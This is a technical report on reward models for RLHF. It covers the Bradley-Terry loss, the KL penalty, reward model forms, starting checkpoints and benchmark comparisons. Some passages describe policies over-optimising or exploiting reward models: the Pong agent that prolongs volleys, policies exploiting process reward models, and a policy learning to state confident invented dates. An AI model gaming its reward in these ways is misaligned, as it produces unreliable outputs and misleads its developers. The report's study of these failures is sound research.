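# Choosing the architecture, pretraining and size of a reward model for the policy it trains

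## What a reward model does and which choices have to be made

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores or compares the outputs of another model, called the policy, during the policy's training. In this report, the policy is a language model and its outputs are answers to prompts. Developers need reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had at most 60,000 human labels for a run in which the policy wrote two million pieces of text. They fitted a reward model to the labels and used it to score everything the policy wrote.

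The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. OpenAI applied these steps to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers domains such as mathematics, where answers can be checked. Reward models matter most where quality is hard to specify. Lambert writes that best practices for training one "are not strongly established" and vary with the application, so developers have to decide how to train theirs.

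### The training loop

The policy starts as a copy of a language model that has been trained to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model takes each prompt and its answer and outputs a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The slightly changed policy writes the next batch of answers.

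Whether a score is high depends on the prompt. If nearly every answer to an easy prompt scores 2, a score of 2 is no evidence that a particular answer was good. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in most of the early work, therefore uses a value model, which predicts the reward still to come given the prompt and the answer so far. PPO favours the steps that turn out better than predicted. The predictions also help PPO identify which tokens (words or pieces of words) contributed to the reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the reward model gave one score per finished summary, and the policy had to learn which of several dozen tokens were responsible for it.

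The last model is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. It provides the probability that the original model gave to each answer, so we can measure how far the policy has drifted. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes NVIDIA's training toolkit, sets out the four models as follows.

| Model | What it does | Weights change during reinforcement learning? | Usual starting point |
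|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | The SFT model |
| Reference model | Gives the original probability of each answer | No | The SFT model |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No | The SFT model plus a score output, trained on preferences |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes | The reward model |

The last row affects compute because a value model that starts from the reward model has the same size, and it has to be trained as well as run. A larger reward model can therefore add more compute than its own scoring requires. Some reinforcement learning methods avoid this by not using a value model.

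### The Bradley-Terry loss

The reward model in this loop is scalar, meaning it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. People rarely supply such numbers directly. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and that their scores drifted as the policy changed. Comparisons worked better. The usual training data are preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one.

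The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects scores to labels. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person chose.

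Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4, and the person preferred the first. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that preference is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the person had preferred the second answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which widens the gap in the first case and narrows or reverses it in the second. A reward model that always gives both answers the same score has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every pair.

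Only differences between scores count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The loss should not be expected to reach zero, because people disagree about which answer is better. Researchers in the same project agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so a prediction of 0.69 may fairly describe a contested pair. The formula also assumes, optimistically, that people stop making errors once the gap between scores is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

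### The KL penalty

If the score is all that counts, the policy can end up far from sensible text. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a policy that they had trained for positive sentiment with no limit on drift, and the samples are strings of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from each score:

total reward = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

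Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving that answer, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 1.2 and the policy is now 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30, which lowers the score to about 0.90. The average log ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, so the penalty is called a KL penalty.

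Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for the design of a reward model, because its scores can be trusted only on outputs similar to its training data.

β determines how strongly those scores affect the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ideal policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). The scores of the two answers above differ by 0.8, so a β of 1 multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 2.2, while a β of 0.1 multiplies them by e^8, or nearly 3,000. The odds change by the same factor even if the gap is a reward model error.

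### Over-optimisation and best-of-n

Over-optimisation begins when further training keeps raising the reward model's score but lowers true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the game Pong only on comparisons from the start of the run. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed guarded against this.

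Measuring true quality is expensive because it takes fresh human judgements at every stage of training. Experiments therefore often use a gold evaluator, a stronger model that stands in for human preference. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They found that the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

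They did the same with best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This also shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. Sixteen samples give 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a thousand give 5.9, and it takes 60,000 to reach 10. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for a similar amount of optimisation, so the same KL figure corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

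The KL penalty is a weaker defence than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that changing its strength made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence, and that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Either way, someone still has to decide how far the policy may drift from its starting point.

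*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ties how far the policy should be allowed to drift, measured by KL divergence, to the amount of preference data. Its model assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The achievable gain then grows roughly as the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Drift beyond that logarithm brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the useful drift would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The derivation is stylised, but the square-root-of-logarithm curve fitted the paper's experiments with language models well. It suggests that adding more labels alone is a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise against.

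### How pretraining and size became choices

The first reward models of this kind were tiny. Christiano and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games from human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. The reward model was a separate network with two layers of 64 units for the robots and a small image network for Atari, and in both cases they averaged three such networks. The tasks involved no language, and the reward models did not start from a pretrained model. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues needed a reward model that could understand text, so they took GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and added a randomly initialised linear layer that output the score. The policy started from the same model. They also tried using a single network as both policy and reward model, but could not make it work. The reward model had so few labels compared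 with the policy's millions of samples that it tended to overfit. They therefore kept the two separate, and a developer could now choose the pretraining and size of each.

Early practice made little use of that freedom. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model, policy and value model were the same size. This is a natural default when all three start from one SFT model, but it is not evidence that the sizes have to match.

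### Size, capability and compute per judgement

"As large as the policy" can refer to parameter count, capability at judging, or the compute spent on each judgement. These often increase together, which is presumably why people conflate them, but one can increase without the others.

Parameter count is the number of weights in the model. It largely determines how much memory the model takes and how much computation it needs per token, and a developer knows it before training starts. Capability at judging is how reliably the model identifies the better answer among those the policy writes. It has to be measured, and it depends on the preference data as well as on the weights. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size they tested, including 3 billion parameters, stayed close to chance. The larger models did not need substantially fewer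 comparisons to do better than chance, although the paper notes that some of the team's other internal findings disagreed.

Judging an answer is also a different task from producing one. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it. They used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and no one had to know which forces to apply at which joint. A supervisor (any model whose scores, labels or comparisons train the policy) might likewise be worse than the policy at producing answers but still good enough to rank them. It is less clear how far this applies to long proofs or large programs, where recognising a good answer may itself be hard.

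A reward model can use more or less compute per judgement with the same weights. A scalar reward model reads the answer once. A generative reward model, which gives its verdict as text, can write out its reasoning first. The judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) writes a justification against five criteria and then a score out of 5. If the answer is 300 tokens long and the reasoning is 900, the model processes four times as many tokens as it would by only reading the answer, and it has to generate the reasoning tokens one at a time. A small model that reasons at length may therefore use more compute per judgement than a larger one that only reads the answer.

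An experiment that varies only a reward model's parameter count cannot show whether it must be as capable as the policy it trains. A small reward model may do well because the task is easy to judge, and a large one may fail because it had too little training data.

### The order of the choices

The developer first chooses the form of the supervisor, which can be a scalar reward model, a generative one, or a grader that checks each output against a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). The next choices are the starting checkpoint, which is the saved model whose weights the reward model starts from, and how to fine-tune it. Before fine-tuning, the developer can add preference pretraining, a large extra training stage on cheap comparisons. The developer also chooses the supervisor's size relative to the policy, and a reward model that has to infer what people want may need a quite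 different size from a grader that is given the answer. The policy itself, or a closely related model, could also serve as the supervisor. Whichever supervisor the developer picks needs testing before any policy trains against it. If the policy is more capable than every available supervisor, the developer needs scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to keep supervision accurate in that case. Compute and memory limit the options at every step, so it helps to estimate them early.

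## Choosing the form of the reward model

A language model processes an answer one token at a time. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and its final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model can base its judgment on the hidden state, the probabilities, or text that it then generates. Its input can include one answer or two.

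### A scalar head on the last token

A scalar reward model replaces the final layer with a linear head, a list of weights u with one weight for each number in the hidden state. The score is the dot product of the two:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of answer y to prompt x. In a standard language model, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last one covers the whole answer. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs and normally updates the rest of the network as well as the head.

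Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how such a model generalises. If training changes only the head, a small step on one preference pair changes the score of any other answer in proportion to

h(other) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

Training a scalar reward model on a pair of answers raises a third answer's score if the third answer's hidden state is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's, even if the answers share no words. The reward model therefore depends heavily on what its language model already represents as similar.

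A scalar reward model suits a developer who has plenty of preference pairs and needs to score a policy's outputs millions of times. It does best at the task it is trained on, which is choosing the better of two answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) compared Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters and 26 million training pairs, with the paper's own 27-billion-parameter judge. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the scalar model was right 95% of the time and the judge 89%. In classifying single answers as correct or incorrect, the scalar model was right 67% of the time and the judge 74%.

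Scores are also hard to interpret outside one prompt, because their zero point is arbitrary. Agnihotri and Kapoor treated the scalar model's raw scores as log-odds of being correct and passed them through the logistic function. The result was 0.90, while the true rate was 0.47.

### Comparing two answers at once

A pairwise model reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts which answer people prefer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. One joins the three texts with separators and puts a classification head on the last token. The other adds a written instruction to output 1 or 2 and uses the model's raw score for one of those tokens. Both are trained as ordinary classifiers on the preference labels. Comparing the answers directly should help when two solutions differ in a single line.

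The order of the answers affects the verdict because the second answer's tokens can draw on the first answer, but not the reverse. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output still depends heavily on it. Running the model in both orders and averaging the results is safer but takes twice the compute.

Comparing answers in pairs takes much more compute than scoring each one separately. If the policy writes eight answers to one prompt, a scalar model needs eight passes. Comparing all pairs takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 passes, or 56 if each pair is read in both orders, and each pass is longer because it contains two answers. With a 200-token prompt and 300-token answers, the scalar model reads 4,000 tokens and the pairwise model reads 22,400, or 44,800 in both orders. A knockout tournament finds a winner in seven comparisons but doesn't rank the rest.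 Agnihotri and Kapoor report that Kimi K3's developers rank candidates for the 2026 language model in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

A pairwise reward model can be only slightly more accurate than a scalar one. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one of each from the same 27-billion-parameter language model, Gemma-2-27B, with training data as similar as the two forms allowed. The pairwise model averaged 69.0 over four sets of benchmark results, and the scalar model averaged 68.6. A pairwise model can't score a single answer in isolation, and it makes most sense for choosing among a handful of finished answers.

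### Preference cycles

Pairwise models can represent cyclic preferences, which scalar models cannot. Suppose people prefer answer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. A scalar model would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers satisfy. If the three preferences are equally common and equally strong, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance that either answer in a pair is preferred.

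The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues handles cycles at close to the cost of a scalar model. It reads each answer separately and outputs a vector. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, (a, b), and the score for answer 1 over answer 2 is

s(1 over 2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

The logistic function turns s into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Swapping the answers only flips the sign of s, so their order doesn't affect which one the model prefers. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a₁ − a₂ and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

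For vectors of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. If A, B and C lie on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each step round the circle gives s = 0.87, so the model predicts that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with 70% probability. The full version uses several such pairs of entries, and an extra layer weights each pair based on the prompt. Eight answers need eight passes through the model, after which all 28 comparisons take only a little arithmetic.

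Zhang and colleagues tested this on four datasets built to contain cycles among qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. On comparisons held back from training, the general preference model was right every time, and a Bradley-Terry model was right between 50% and 63% of the time. The paper compares the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing. That is a little harsh, because any ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at most two of the three comparisons right, which limits a scalar model to about 67% on these cycles.

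It is less clear how much cycles matter in ordinary preference data. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the vector form raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with 8 billion parameters. The results for policy training are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy by averaging each answer's score against the policy's other answers to the same prompt. The policy trained with the 2-billion-parameter vector model beat GPT-4-turbo's answers 48% of the time, against 44% for one trained with a Bradley-Terry model, but its answers were also about 20% longer. After a correction for length, its win rate was 38%, against 42% for the Bradley-Terry policy.

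### A probability without any writing

A generative reward model can give its verdict immediately. The developer asks the model whether the answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Training uses the usual language-modelling loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct verdict. Because the model keeps its original final layer, a developer can reword the question without retraining, or use an instruction-following model as a judge with no extra training. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about scalar heads also held for judges of this kind.

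The probabilities tend to be overconfident, and they shift with the order in which the options appear. Agnihotri and Kapoor set out to correct both faults. Their judge, built by the company FuturixAI on Qwen3.8-27B, reads the last hidden state through a special head that spreads probability over a list of named options. They ask it whether the final answer is correct, once with each option first, and average the two results to get p. A final adjustment makes p match observed accuracy:

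reward = σ( 1.04 × ln( p / (1 − p) ) − 0.56 )

Here σ is the logistic function. The two constants come from 1,024 labelled answers that other models wrote to maths problems. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of about 0.71.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, on maths problems using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average, so it needs no value model. Each run lasted 100 steps, and only the reward differed between runs. The results on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, were as follows.

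| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Next-token probabilities from the same 27B model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Check against the reference answer | 76.9% |

The policy trained with the judge did as well as one trained with reference answers, even though the judge had no access to them. The reward also continued to track correctness as the policy changed. Its average calibration error (the gap between stated probability and actual accuracy) was 0.074, about half that of the ordinary next-token readout.

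But the judge is more than 15 times the size of the policy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor warn that much of the gain may come from a strong model passing on its ability to a weaker one. The table gives this some support, because the same 27-billion-parameter model with the ordinary readout came within 1.3 points, a gap that is within the noise with one run per reward. The experiment included no policy trained against a scalar reward model, so it can't show that a calibrated probability is a better training reward than a scalar score.

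The calibration also failed when the problems got harder. On problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. The policy trained on those problems still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, and the difference was again within the noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. This form suits tasks where answers are right or wrong but no reference answer exists, provided the developer can label a small sample of answers like those the policy will produce.

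### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that writes out its reasoning first can check an answer before giving a verdict. It is harder to train, because preference data contain labels but no reasoning to imitate. Liu and colleagues solved this in DeepSeek-GRM, which they also built on Gemma-2-27B. The model reads the prompt and any number of answers, writes principles suited to that prompt, criticises each answer against them and scores it with a whole number from 1 to 10.

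Its training has two stages. In the first, an existing model writes several judgements of each example. The developers discard the judgements that disagree with the known label, along with any example that every attempt got right, and fine-tune on the rest. The second stage applies GRPO to the judge. A judgement receives a reward of 1 if it gives the top score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise. The principles seem to help, since the average benchmark score fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them.

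The text of a judgement varies from one sample to the next, so the developer can sample several judgements and add up their scores. With 32 judgements, each scored from 1 to 10, the total can be any whole number from 32 to 320, which is a much finer scale than a single score gives. A scalar model returns the same number every time, so running it again adds no information. Liu and colleagues also trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that predicts whether a judgement is correct, and kept only the half of the judgements that it rated most likely to be correct.

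| Judgements per example | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 1, taking the most probable token at each step | 69.9 |
| 8, added up | 70.6 |
| 32, added up | 71.0 |
| 8, filtered by the meta reward model | 72.0 |
| 32, filtered by the meta reward model | 72.8 |

Going from 8 to 32 judgements takes four times the compute and adds less than one point. The filter helps more, since 8 filtered judgements beat 32 unfiltered ones. A hybrid that writes a critique and then reads the score from a scalar head gained only 0.3 points from 8 samples, because its scores barely moved even when the critiques changed a lot.

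The scalar model from the same base did better on questions with checkable answers, scoring 66.7 to DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8, but worse on RMB, a broader benchmark, scoring 57.9 to DeepSeek-GRM's 69.0. A reasoning judge therefore looks most useful where the criteria change from prompt to prompt. These are benchmark results, and Liu and colleagues leave training policies with such judges to future work. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek has since replaced scalar reward models with a generative one guided by rubrics to train DeepSeek-V4 (2026).

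Written reasoning is of limited use if the judge makes calculation errors. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge with 4 billion parameters a Python interpreter. The judge checks each solution twice. The forward check breaks the solution into steps and tests whether each follows from the one before, running code for any calculations. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem. The score is the probability of the token "True" at the end. The judge learned from 15,000 synthetic examples of these checks, followed by GRPO on 50,000 more.

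The team used the tool-using judge for best-of-n on MATH500. With 128 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a scalar model with 70 billion parameters. That comparison overstates the new design's advantage, because the scalar model learned general preferences and can't reason in writing. Qwen3-4B, the language model the judge was built from, reached 72.4% by reasoning without tools or special training, so tools, two-way checking and training together added 6.6 points.

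Each judgement took an average of 8,349 tokens and 1.6 interpreter calls, compared with 2,560 tokens for the plain judge. A policy run that scores 256 answers per step, as Agnihotri and Kapoor's did, would need over two million judging tokens for each step. The team tested the judge for choosing and revising solutions but did not train a policy against it. For now, it suits tasks that need only a few important judgements.

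### Separate scores for qualities and for steps

A developer can attach several heads to the same hidden state, one for each quality, such as accuracy, safety and brevity. Each head usually learns from ratings of its own quality, with a squared-error loss, and a weighted sum of their scores gives the reward. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3, an answer that scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity gets a reward of 0.69. The developer can see why an answer scored well and change the balance without retraining, but needs ratings for every quality and must choose the weights or train a network to set them. If the weights are fixed for each prompt, the reward is still one number per answer, so the model still cannot represent preference cycles.

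ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, averaged 69.2 on the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, slightly above their 27-billion-parameter scalar model. The two models were trained on different data, so the result can't be credited to the extra heads alone.

The head can also read the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and give one score per step, which makes it a process reward model. The usual loss is cross-entropy on labels that mark each step as right or wrong. Human labels are expensive, so developers often estimate them by having a model finish the solution many times after a given step. If the model rarely succeeds, that step was probably a mistake. Process reward models suit long solutions, where a single score at the end can't locate the error.

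Process reward models vary widely in quality. In the AgentV-RL comparison, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model for maths, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached 70.2% with best-of-128, well above the 70-billion-parameter scalar model. Another, EurusPRM-Stage2, fell from 36% to 31% as the number of solutions rose from 32 to 128, which is the pattern of over-optimisation. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier work in which policies learned to exploit process reward models during reinforcement learning.

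A separate model for judging steps may not be necessary. Agnihotri and Kapoor used their general judge to check whether each step was correct, and scored the results with a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. The judge scored 0.77 without any training on step labels, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 0.72. However, the judge is almost four times as large.

### The implicit reward in DPO

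Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by taking their formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with its factor of e^(r/β), and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. With y₁ as the preferred answer and y₂ as the rejected one, the loss becomes

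loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β ln( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer half as likely. Each answer's implicit reward is β times the log of its probability ratio, the same term that RLHF subtracts as a penalty. The implicit rewards are therefore 0.30 and −0.07, so the predicted probability of the preference is 0.59 and the loss is 0.53.

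Any policy trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a reward model for best-of-n or for training another policy, which avoids training a separate reward model. Scoring each answer takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) advises against using DPO policies this way because it found implicit rewards consistently worse than explicit reward models among models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

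An implicit reward model can recognise good answers without learning to write them, which is evidence against the idea that the implicit form is worse because it has to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. Their implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than a scalar head, but never produced a valid one itself.

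They trace the weakness to individual words. Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so making one word more likely lowers the probability of others that could replace it, including synonyms. In one experiment they trained both forms on four handwritten replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both ranked those replies perfectly. On reworded versions, the scalar heads were still right every time, but the implicit reward models were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training must have pushed the reworded replies in the wrong direction.

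Changes of subject did less harm than changes of wording. After training on general chat data, the implicit models again did worse than scalar heads on paraphrased or translated answers, but they did as well or better on maths or code. DPO remains a reasonable way to train a policy, but its implicit reward is a poor choice for scoring answers whose wording may drift, as it does when a policy trains against that reward.

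### Small encoder-only models

The forms above usually start from a decoder, a language model that generates text. An encoder represents each token using the text both before and after it, which suits classification, though it can't generate text. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder trained on 2 trillion tokens, which brought this older design closer to the amount of training data used for current language models.

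*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports that encoders with as few as 400 million parameters compete with models over 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety, though none did well in every domain. PrefBERT, from *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), has 150 million parameters, but its task is easier because it is given a reference answer along with the policy's answer. It was trained on answers rated 1 to 5 against a reference, and it outputs a score between 0 and 1 that is used as the reward in GRPO. An encoder suits a narrow domain or limited memory. It can't start from the policy's own SFT model, so the developer loses any benefit the reward model would have inherited from it.

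### The forms compared

The scalar head is still the sensible default for a long training run with many preference pairs. The other forms are worth using only for a specific reason, such as criteria that vary by prompt or solutions that are hard to check.

| Form | Output | Cost per judgement | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | One number | One pass per answer | Scores not comparable across prompts; no cycles |
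| Pairwise model | Which of two answers is better | One pass over both answers; 28 or 56 for all pairs of eight | Depends on order; can't score one answer alone |
| General preference model | A vector for each answer | One pass per answer, then arithmetic | Led to longer answers in policy training |
| Generative, immediate verdict | Probability of a verdict | One pass per question and option order | Overconfident on hard problems |
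| Generative, reasoning first | Text and a score | A written critique for every sample | Slow; weaker than a scalar model on checkable questions |
| Tool-using verifier | Text and a probability | About 8,300 tokens and 1.6 tool calls | Too slow for most policy training |
| Several heads | One number per quality | One pass per answer | Needs ratings for each quality, and weights |
| Process reward model | One number per step | One pass per solution | Expensive labels; policies exploit it |
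| Implicit reward in DPO | A log ratio | One pass each through policy and reference model | Misjudges reworded answers |
| Encoder-only model | One number | One pass through a small model | Uneven across domains |

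## Choosing a starting checkpoint and fine-tuning it

Preference datasets are too small to teach a reward model language, so it has to start from a checkpoint that already understands language. The simplest choice is a pretrained base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Developers can also start from an SFT model, or from a finished chat model that has gone through preference training or reinforcement learning after SFT. Once the policy has changed and they have collected new preference pairs, they can also start from an earlier reward model.

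### Base model, SFT model or chat model

Most of the benefit comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several checkpoints descended from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on RewardBench, whose overall score averages accuracy on four kinds of preference pair.

| Starting checkpoint | Training after pretraining | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
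|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Hermes 3 | SFT and DPO | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta's full chat training | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

The reward model initialized from the base model did almost as well as the others on easy chat pairs. It was close to chance on hard chat pairs and weak on safety, and SFT raised both scores by 17 to 20 points. This fits Razin and colleagues' account, in which a scalar head depends on what the network already represents as similar. A base model has been trained on few refusals or carefully followed instructions, so its representations are presumably less useful for distinguishing good ones from bad ones.

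Using the checkpoints that Tulu 3's developers released from the end of each training stage, Ahrabian and colleagues found that the alignment steps after SFT slightly lowered the reward model's score, by 3% to 5%. The comparison with Meta's chat model is less controlled because Meta used a different SFT recipe. *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the benchmark, also reports strong results from Llama 3.1 Instruct. On this evidence, a base model is a poor starting point, and the choice between an SFT model and a finished chat model matters much less.

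### Sharing a checkpoint with the policy

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives an influential reason for starting the reward model from a chat checkpoint. The reward model then has the same knowledge as the chat model. Otherwise their knowledge could differ, and the reward model might favour hallucinations (invented facts).

Suppose a user asks when a minor composer was born. If the reward model has no information about the composer, it has to score the answers by their style. A precise, confident date may resemble the answers people preferred in the training data more closely than an admission of ignorance does. The policy would then learn to give dates whether or not they are right. A reward model that began as a copy of the policy at least starts with whatever the policy had learned about the composer.

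But if neither network has learned the date, starting both from the same checkpoint doesn't help. Strictly, the argument supports using a reward model with at least as much knowledge as the policy, and a larger or better-trained model from elsewhere could also meet that requirement. *Llama 2* offers the argument as a rationale, not as an experimental result. OpenAI took a different approach a year earlier, when it trained InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters.

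Later work supports sharing a checkpoint more clearly than it supports the reason given for it. In PPO runs for *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models from a different lineage than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they scored well on the benchmark. The result is an average over nine tasks, so it doesn't show whether hallucinations caused the failures. However, a reward model that is closely related to the policy may share its mistakes.

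### Choosing a model family

Even when the policy comes from an open model family, another family may give a better reward model. Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Llama 3 was the default choice at the time, and half of the 30 best entries on RewardBench used it. Within each size group, the best alternative beat the Llama model by 3% to 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were the most reliable alternatives.

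No model family is the best starting point in every case. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI trained the seven scalar reward models in their main series on the same 26 million preference pairs. The one that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, and the one that started from Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3. Because the two models had the same size and training data, the 6.5-point difference came from the starting checkpoint. Llama had no such lead among the smaller models.

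Training a reward model from every candidate checkpoint is expensive, so it would help to predict the best one from published benchmarks. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 33 benchmarks, and many had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the finished reward model's score. However, a developer cares about the few best checkpoints, and a benchmark with a high correlation across 40 models can still get the top five wrong.

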